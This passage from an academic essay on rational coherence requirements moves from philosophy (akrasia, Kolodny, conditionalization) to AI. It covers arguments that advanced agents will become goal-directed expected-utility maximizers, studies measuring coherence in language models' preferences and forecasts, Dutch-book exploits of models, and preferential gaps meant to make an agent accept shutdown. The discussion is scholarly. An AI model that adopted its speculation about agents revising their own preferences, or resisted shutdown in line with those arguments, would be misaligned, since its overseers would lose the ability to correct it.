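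Some respondents may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who wasn't a feminist, in which case they made no mistake. But unless that explains nearly all the answers, Worsnip must either say that these people didn't really know what they thought or take the probability rules off the list. The test doesn't put conditionalization on the list either. The farmer can be fully aware in the morning that her credence was 0.6 and is now 0.4, and feel no pressure to change it.

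Akrasia is difficult here too, since people often know that they don't intend to do what they ought. Worsnip suggests that incoherence comes in degrees, and that the disposition to resolve akrasia is weak enough for other things to block it. Fullhart and Martinez object that people give up contradictory beliefs because they see that both can't be true, so the disposition seems to be a result of incoherence, not what incoherence is. Fink argues in *What (in)coherence is not* that the theory also counts agents as incoherent simply for having a single attitude.

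Daoust concludes that nobody has a workable account of coherence and considers three responses. We could stop separating structural from substantive rationality. We could accept that the requirements have different sources, so that sure loss explains some and something else explains the rest. Or we could keep looking for a single source, which Daoust finds too ambitious. The second response fits the evidence best, because no theory yields all of acyclicity, the probability rules, conditionalization and the ban on akrasia without further controversial assumptions. If it is right, an argument for one requirement gives little support to the others.

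### When requirements conflict

A list could also contain requirements that an agent cannot always meet together. Broome discusses Huckleberry Finn, who believes that he ought to hand over Jim, a man escaping from slavery. Huck breaks a requirement if he doesn't intend to hand Jim over. But that intention might clash with so many of his other moral beliefs that he would be more rational overall without it.

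On a wide-scope reading, Huck can satisfy the requirement by giving up the belief. That is harder if the belief is well supported. Suppose a respected statistician wrongly assures the farmer that her evidence supports a credence of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain. If she adopts those credences, she breaks the probability rules. If she believes the statistician but adopts different credences, they don't match her own view of the evidence. She can satisfy both requirements by distrusting the statistician, but she may have excellent reasons for trust. Some philosophers conclude that structural and substantive rationality can conflict. Others would say that her evidence can't support a false belief about what it supports, or that the mismatch is sometimes rational.

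Conflicts make it harder to say which of two agents is more rational. For Broome, an agent becomes more rational if it meets all the requirements it met before and some others too. If it starts to meet some requirements but stops meeting others, we have to compare their importance, and Broome thinks our sense of their importance is very indeterminate. If an agent removes a cycle from its preferences but starts to ignore its own judgements, there may be no fact about whether it has become more rational.

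### Kolodny's question

Even a complete list would not show that anyone has a reason to follow it. Worsnip compares coherence requirements with those of Victorian etiquette, which are real in the sense that people can be right or wrong about them, but which carry no authority of their own. Kolodny asked in "Why Be Rational?" (2005) whether coherence requirements have any such authority.

Part of the difficulty is that a reason to be coherent seems to create other reasons too easily. If Ava had a reason to follow the narrow-scope rule, her terrible belief would give her a reason to intend to extinguish human life. The wide-scope reading seems to avoid this, because she can comply by dropping the belief. But Joseph Raz pointed out that forming the intention would also be an effective way to comply. If we have some reason to take any effective means to what we have reason to do, Ava still has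 a reason to form the intention. Defenders of coherence can reject that principle, though it is plausible in ordinary cases.

Kolodny also doubts that a reason to be coherent could play any part in deliberation. When people decide what to believe, they consider evidence about the world, not how coherent their beliefs would be. Someone who removes a contradiction does so because one of the beliefs must be false. Some philosophers reply that coherence is worth having for its own sake and needs no further justification, but critics think pursuing it that way would be a strange fetish.

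Kolodny argues that coherence only seems to have authority. People who believe they have conclusive reason to do something will feel that they must intend to do it, because as they see it the reasons are there. This explanation fits akrasia but not incoherent credences, such as 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain, since someone can have those credences without any belief about reasons.

The question matters for predictions as well as for criticism. The prediction that a very intelligent agent would become coherent because it saw reason to depends on there being such a reason. If there is none, the agent could understand every requirement and respond perfectly to its reasons without trying to be coherent. The prediction would then need another basis, such as the prospect of actual losses.

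### What an open list leaves in place

Many conclusions about ideal agents depend on only a few requirements:

| Conclusion about the agent | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Among any finite number of options, there is at least one to which it prefers no other | No preference cycles |
| It prefers an early shutdown to a late one, or the reverse, or is exactly indifferent | Completeness |
| It will agree with another agent that had the same initial credences and learned the same things | Conditionalization by both agents |
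| It ranks prospects with known probabilities by their expected utility | All four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms |

Someone can accept the first conclusion without taking a view on Independence or akrasia. The last conclusion is easier to undermine, because a good objection to any one of the four axioms removes its support. But a weaker conclusion may still hold. An agent with Buchak's attitude to risk violates Independence, but it still has complete and transitive preferences and a definite formula for ranking gambles.

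The agent's actions don't follow from any of the four conclusions. An agent could rank every prospect by its expected utility and then fail to intend the best one, or intend it but neglect the means of achieving it. Decision theorists usually avoid the problem by treating preferences as dispositions to choose. If preferences are more like judgements of what is better, predicting the agent's actions also requires something like Broome's rules about intentions, which are on neither of the lists from decision theory.

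Claims about what a fully rational agent would want depend on the whole list of requirements. Broome defines a fully rational person as someone who meets every requirement that applies to them. The philosopher Michael Smith explains reasons for action in terms of what an agent who met all the requirements of rationality would desire. On his account, adding a requirement to the list could change what people have reason to do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is usually more than one way to make a set of attitudes coherent, so even with a complete list there may be no single answer to what an agent would want once it had removed every conflict.

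## Whether the requirements apply to trained AI systems

Forecasts about AI seldom use a full list of requirements. Most use only the axioms of expected utility theory and the idea that breaking them puts an agent at a disadvantage. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, predicted that self-improving systems will represent their goals as utility functions and try to act in an economically rational way. Omohundro calls these tendencies drives because they will appear unless something counteracts them. In Self-Aware Systems' *AGI 08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro gives the example of a chess program that is also meant to play checkers, and so has to weigh one game against the other.

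Incoherent preferences are supposed to harm an agent by leading it to make dominated choices. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* quotes Omohundro's example of someone who prefers San Francisco to San Jose, Oakland to San Francisco, and San Jose to Oakland, and who will waste a lot of money on taxis. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), applies the same idea to whatever process produces the agent, arguing that a process that optimizes strongly enough will tend to find and remove such waste.

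*AI prediction case study 5*, an assessment of Omohundro's prediction, objects that showing that an agent is exploitable does not show that anything will drive it to change. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, concludes that the argument as a whole fails. Harris's *Summary* of that paper lists three claims the argument needs: that AI will avoid exploitation, that avoiding exploitation means maximizing expected utility, and that we can predict what an agent that maximizes expected utility will do. Thornley's agents with preferential gaps already count against the second claim, and the other two also have problems.

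### Whether maximizing utility predicts any behaviour

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2018 that every possible behaviour maximizes some utility function. Even a machine that only twitches on the ground maximizes expected utility if we assign utility 1 to the exact history in which it makes those twitches and 0 to every other history. Likewise, the taxi passenger may have wanted a round trip. So we can't predict anything about what an AI will do from the fact that it maximizes expected utility unless we also know something about its utility function.

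This is the problem of when two outcomes count as the same, which arose for the coffee drinker. One could solve it here by distinguishing two histories only if a designer or a training process would select for the difference. Nobody would select a machine for one exact pattern of twitches, so this would exclude that utility function. But the forecast would then depend on what designers and training processes select for, which the axioms don't specify.

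Grace (2021) replies to Shah in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, a post for the research group AI Impacts. Grace accepts that any behaviour could be coherent, but points out that a consideration can make some behaviours more likely without ruling any out. Grace also argues that coherence depends on an agent's actual preferences and beliefs, not only on what an observer could attribute to it. For example, two parked cars with a couple in each may look the same from outside. One couple is happy to sit there, while the other is stuck because one of them wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. The second car is more likely to drive off eventually. Similarly, a twitching machine with conflicting preferences would have a reason to change, even if some utility function fits its twitches.

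According to AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), an agent will reform its inconsistent preferences only under roughly four conditions. It must be able to detect the inconsistency. The realistic chance of loss must be large enough to make the problem a priority. The agent must respond to the prospect of loss by becoming coherent, rather than accepting the loss because each trade was good. And it must be able to alter its own preferences.

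A language model in ordinary use does not meet the last condition, since it cannot retrain itself. Its developers can retrain it, and they may have a similar motive. In one of Grace's examples, you refuse to pay $13 for a red ball, and your AI then buys you one for $15 because it is Tuesday. Together you could have got the ball for $2 less, so you have a reason to fix the AI.

Grace expects reform to make agents more goal-directed on average. An agent that trades a red ball for anywhere between ten and fifteen blue ones will probably settle on about twelve. It is unlikely to start valuing an elaborate sequence of trades for its own sake. It will then waste less and pursue much the same goals more effectively. But Grace doesn't know how strong this pressure is, and notes that it has not made humans coherent about the Allais choices. Shah responded that Grace was answering a different claim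 from the one Shah intended. Their positions are compatible if Shah denies only that coherence guarantees goal-directed behaviour.

### What coherence costs

Even an agent that could change itself to meet the coherence requirements might do better to spend its time on other things. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* reports Bales's argument that behaving like an expected-utility maximizer can take a lot of resources and bring limited benefits. When a utility function is too hard to maximize exactly, as many are, an agent must either maximize it approximately and break the axioms, or obey the axioms and give up on getting close to the best result by that function. An agent that cares about results may reasonably prefer to break the axioms.

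That argument concerns choices, but a similar one applies to updating. An agent with opinions about 30 yes-or-no questions has to consider more than a billion (2³⁰) combinations of answers. Unless the questions are related in some simple way, exact conditionalization means revising a credence for each combination whenever the agent learns something. A rough method that takes a second will often be more useful. The accuracy arguments don't account for this, because they compare plans only by the resulting credences and not by the computation needed to calculate them.

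Competition might not eliminate such shortcuts either. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite economic work suggesting that competitive markets can protect people whose preferences violate expected utility theory, and that such preferences can survive evolution.

The forecast, as Grace reconstructs it, is that advanced AI will become more coherent until further improvement is not worth the effort, and that by then humans may be unable to find the remaining inconsistencies. The forecast is plausible for simple money pumps, which are easy to detect. It gives much less reason to expect exact Bayesian updating or a single utility function that covers every possible choice.

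### Whether a model of text should be coherent

These arguments concern what AI systems will do. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) ask whether the requirements apply to language models at all. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational because they break a requirement. Hofweber and colleagues use "arational" for things to which no requirement applies, such as a toaster.

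They argue that a language model trained only to predict text belongs with the toaster, even if its internal states represent the world. Their reason is that beliefs are correct only if they are true. If you are not the head chef at a French restaurant, believing that you are is a mistake, but imagining it is not. The internal states of a model trained only on text are supposed to help it predict how text continues, so a false picture of the world that improves its predictions is working as it should.

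Training also doesn't push such a model to avoid contradictions. The text it learns from comes from many people who disagree, so an accurate model of that text will reproduce their disagreements. People, by contrast, learn from a world that contains no contradictions.

Further training can change this. Developers commonly ask people to rate a model's answers and then train the model to produce higher-rated ones. If the ratings reward truthfulness, the model's internal states acquire the function of being true and may become beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues think the same could happen to a model with suitable perception, or to one whose developers deliberately select true text for its training. Text that was true only by accident would not be enough.

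Once a model aims at truth, they argue, contradictory beliefs defeat its aim, and Joyce's accuracy argument applies to its credences as it does to ours. They define those credences using the probabilities of different answers to the question "Is it the case that p?":

credence in p = (probability of assent) / (probability of assent + probability of dissent).

Suppose a model asked whether p is true has a 45% chance of giving some form of yes, a 15% chance of some form of no, and a 40% chance of avoiding the question. Its credence in p is 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75. The definition does not guarantee that its credence in the denial of p will be 0.25, so the model can break the probability rules.

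The weak point is the link between training and standards of correctness. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that human ratings may reward what the raters believe rather than what is true. It is also unclear how a process gives a state its function. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, warn against inferring how a system works from the goal of its training. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, yet humans track the truth in some domains. Hofweber and colleagues could accept this but reply that tracking the truth is different from having truth as a standard. But if selection for reproduction can give human beliefs that standard, we need to know why selection for prediction could never do the same.

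Hofweber and colleagues do not think conditionalization applies to present language models, even truthful ones, because it requires evidence and they see no clear sense in which these models have any. Retraining changes a model's beliefs from outside, so the model isn't revising them in response to reasons. The probability rules still apply to whatever beliefs the model ends up with. The exemption from conditionalization seems harder to defend for recent AI agents, which, as Levine notes, browse the web and run code. An agent that reads an error message and revises its diagnosis of a bug appears to be responding to evidence, although the message reaches it as text.

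### Coherence as a condition for having beliefs

Herrmann and Levinstein approach coherence from the opposite direction. They are interested in methods for finding beliefs inside a model, usually by training a second, simpler model called a probe to read the first model's internal states. They propose four conditions under which an internal state counts as belief-like:

- Accuracy: it is mostly right on questions where we expect the model to know the answer.
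- Coherence: it is close to logically consistent, or close to obeying the probability rules, and it gives the same answer when someone rewords the question.
- Uniformity: it works in the same way for different subjects.
- Use: the model relies on it in producing its output.

All four come in degrees. Coherence matters partly because beliefs should help explain why models succeed, and partly because without it we could not say what a model believes. If a measurement method found that a model believed "seven is larger than two" but doubted "two is smaller than or equal to seven", we would not know which result to trust.

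On Herrmann and Levinstein's view, coherence requirements have authority over the interpreter. If a model's internal states are badly incoherent, we should stop calling them beliefs, and there may be nothing the model ought to fix. Hofweber and colleagues start with a model that has beliefs and derive the requirement from the aim of those beliefs, so for them incoherence is a fault in the model. Herrmann and Levinstein's view resembles the constitutive view of intentions, on which a shopper with no disposition to get on the bike does not really intend to go shopping. Their view supports only a rough version of the requirements, since a system can be coherent enough to have beliefs without being perfectly coherent.

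Coherence alone is also too weak to identify beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that "most Westerners believe this" can be about as consistent across sentences as "this is true", so a probe chosen only for consistency may track the former instead of the latter. Accuracy alone isn't enough either. In earlier work, they tested probes that had correctly sorted common facts from falsehoods more than 80% of the time. When they added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. That result shows a defect in the probes, but it leaves open whether the model itself had coherent beliefs that they failed to find.

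### Measuring the preferences of language models

The largest claim for coherence in trained models comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They described 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer. They put each question in both orders and repeated it, to get the probability that a model would choose x over y. They then tried to fit these probabilities with a model that gives each outcome a typical utility μ and a spread σ:

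P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

The fit improved as models became larger and more capable. Among randomly chosen sets of three outcomes, the largest models had circular preferences less than 1% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from tossing a coin for each comparison. More capable models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average of its outcomes' utilities. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

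The evidence about completeness is weaker. Mazeika and colleagues treat confident choices as a sign of complete preferences, but an agent that is exactly indifferent between two outcomes also has complete preferences. The collector who always breaks ties in favour of family possessions would appear to have no preferential gap between the egg and the album. To find a gap, one would have to slightly improve one option, as in Thornley's test.

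Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, did vary the options this way, but to look for cycles rather than gaps. They took 100 of the outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. They compared every version with 30 other statements, 20 times each. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved A to B. If it instead prefers B to the improved A, and the improved A to the original, its preferences form a cycle.

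The main score is the percentage of seven-version sequences in which the model never becomes less likely to choose the outcome as it improves. The average over 16 model configurations was 59.5%. Models rarely misjudged which version was better, picking the better one about 97% of the time when they compared two versions of the same outcome directly.

| Model | Score without reasoning | Score with reasoning |
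|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron-3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |

Letting the models reason before answering improved five of these six scores. Larger models did not consistently score higher. GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the full GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning, and the small Llama-3.1-8B scored 60.0% without reasoning, slightly more than GPT-5.4 scored with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that training small models on the output of larger ones may make the small models more coherent, but they did not test this.

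However, the score does not count cycles. A model fails the test if it chooses one version 90% of the time and a better version 80% of the time, even though it usually prefers both to the comparison statement. It passes if it always chooses the comparison statement, because its choices never change. Opus 4.6 had the highest score, but that score may partly reflect indifference to the improvements. Its choices varied little between versions, and with reasoning they showed a statistically reliable trend in only 58% of sequences, compared with an average of 77%.

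The two studies may also conflict less than they seem to. Most random sets of three outcomes probably contain large differences in value, whereas Ajayi and colleagues compared versions that differ by small steps. Gustafsson's coffee drinker also falls into a cycle because of differences that are hard to notice. A model's preferences could be stable between very different outcomes but inconsistent between similar ones.

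Some of the results fit the view of Hofweber and colleagues. A version of GLM-4.5 trained only on text scored 10.1%, far below the version with further training. Part of the gap may come from the method, because the researchers calculated the text-only model's choice probabilities directly, which can reveal tiny dips that 20 recorded choices would miss. Models also did worst on subjects where their training text contains deep disagreements. With reasoning, they averaged 39% on personal freedom and 43% on religion, but 89% on life and species. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models may be faithfully reproducing those disagreements.

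Coherence increased with capability in the 2025 study, but not in the 2026 study. Of the newest models in either study, GPT-5.4 still failed about 41% of the sequences when it could reason, and Opus 4.6 failed about 20%. We can infer little from either result about what these models would do as agents with real resources, since both studies relied almost entirely on asking about hypothetical outcomes.

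### Measuring probabilities and updating

In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) reviews the evidence on other requirements. Paleka and colleagues (2025) asked models to forecast logically related events, such as an event and its opposite. They measured inconsistency by how much an adversary could be guaranteed to improve the forecasts without knowing the outcomes. Even models that reasoned at length were substantially inconsistent. Greater consistency was correlated with more accurate forecasts.

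Training a model to be accurate can also make it more consistent. Chandak and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model for forecasting well, and its forecasts became more consistent although the reward did not include consistency. This is unsurprising given the accuracy argument for the probability rules, which implies that training for a better score will tend to remove inconsistencies. But consistency does not guarantee accuracy, because a model can obey the probability rules by treating every combination of events as equally likely, without using any information about the world.

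The results for updating are less favourable to models. Qiu and colleagues (2026) found that language models fail to apply Bayes' rule correctly, but that training them on the predictions of a Bayesian program improved them greatly, including on new tasks. Kim and colleagues (2026) tested the requirement, related to Reflection, that an agent should not expect its predictions to drift in a particular direction. Models violated it, and training them for consistency reduced the violations. In a study that Hofweber and colleagues summarize, Hase and colleagues (2024) edited the beliefs of a model trained on specially constructed text. The model's probabilities reflected how inconsistent that text was before the editing, but afterwards the model fell far short of an ideal Bayesian agent.

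The models in these cases updated well because they were trained to, so the results give little support to the idea that good updating will emerge as a by-product of intelligence. They do show that conditionalization can be a practical target for designers.

Inconsistencies can also cause losses. Chadwick and colleagues (2025) constructed Dutch books and money pumps that directly exploit language models. As more models make purchases for people, developers will have more reason to remove such weaknesses. Grace describes this kind of pressure, and its strength depends on how often anyone exploits the weaknesses.

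### Training on the axioms themselves

Andrews, an economist at MIT, proposes using representation theorems to test AI models. One can check a model's answers against a theorem's axioms without knowing the right answers or asking people to rate anything. The same check can also serve as a penalty during training. The August 2026 version of the proposal sets out three tests but reports no experiments.

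One test asks a model for the probabilities of several related events. The model's penalty is the largest profit a bettor could guarantee by betting against it at those probabilities, with total stakes of at most 1. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.6 to rain and 0.6 to no rain. A bettor sells it half a unit of each bet for 0.30 + 0.30 = 0.60 and pays out 0.50 whether or not it rains, so the penalty is 0.10. If the model gives 0.6 and 0.41 instead, the penalty is only 0.005. The penalty is zero exactly when the answers fit some probability function.

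In another test, the model divides a budget between goods at various prices. If it buys basket X when it could have afforded Y, and then buys Y when X would have been cheaper, no sensible utility function fits its choices. Researchers measure the inconsistency by how far they must shrink the budgets before such contradictions disappear. Chen and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-3.5's choices required reductions of less than 0.3% on average, smaller than those required for human subjects, but the problems were fairly easy, with only two goods.

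The remaining test is whether one set of credences and one utility function explain all of a model's choices when it divides money between investments that pay off in different circumstances. Andrews knows of no study that has applied this test to a language model. In related work, Yamin and colleagues (2026) found that the probabilities models state do not fully explain their decisions. This finding also bears on Herrmann and Levinstein's condition of use, since a stated probability that plays no part in a model's decisions is a poor candidate for a belief.

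If a model passes one of these tests, its answers satisfy everything the relevant theory implies about them. The model might still fail on new questions, and it could pass by learning something useless, such as always dividing a budget equally. Andrews therefore treats the penalties as a supplement to other training, and stresses that a perfectly coherent model could have terrible goals.

The tests also assume that the answers come from a single agent. Language models can adopt many roles, and Andrews suggests fixing one for each set of questions, because it is unclear whether a model playing a cautious investor should agree with the same model playing a gambler. Someone who thinks of the model as the agent will want consistency across roles, but someone who thinks of each role as a separate agent will not, and the theorems cannot settle which view is right.

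A designer still has to choose which axioms to use. Expected utility theory rules out the common preference for known over unknown chances in Ellsberg's urn example. Andrews notes that some people might want a system to be cautious in that way, and weaker axioms would permit it. A designer who wants an agent to have preferential gaps, so that it will accept being shut down, would also have to avoid training it with a penalty that removes those gaps.
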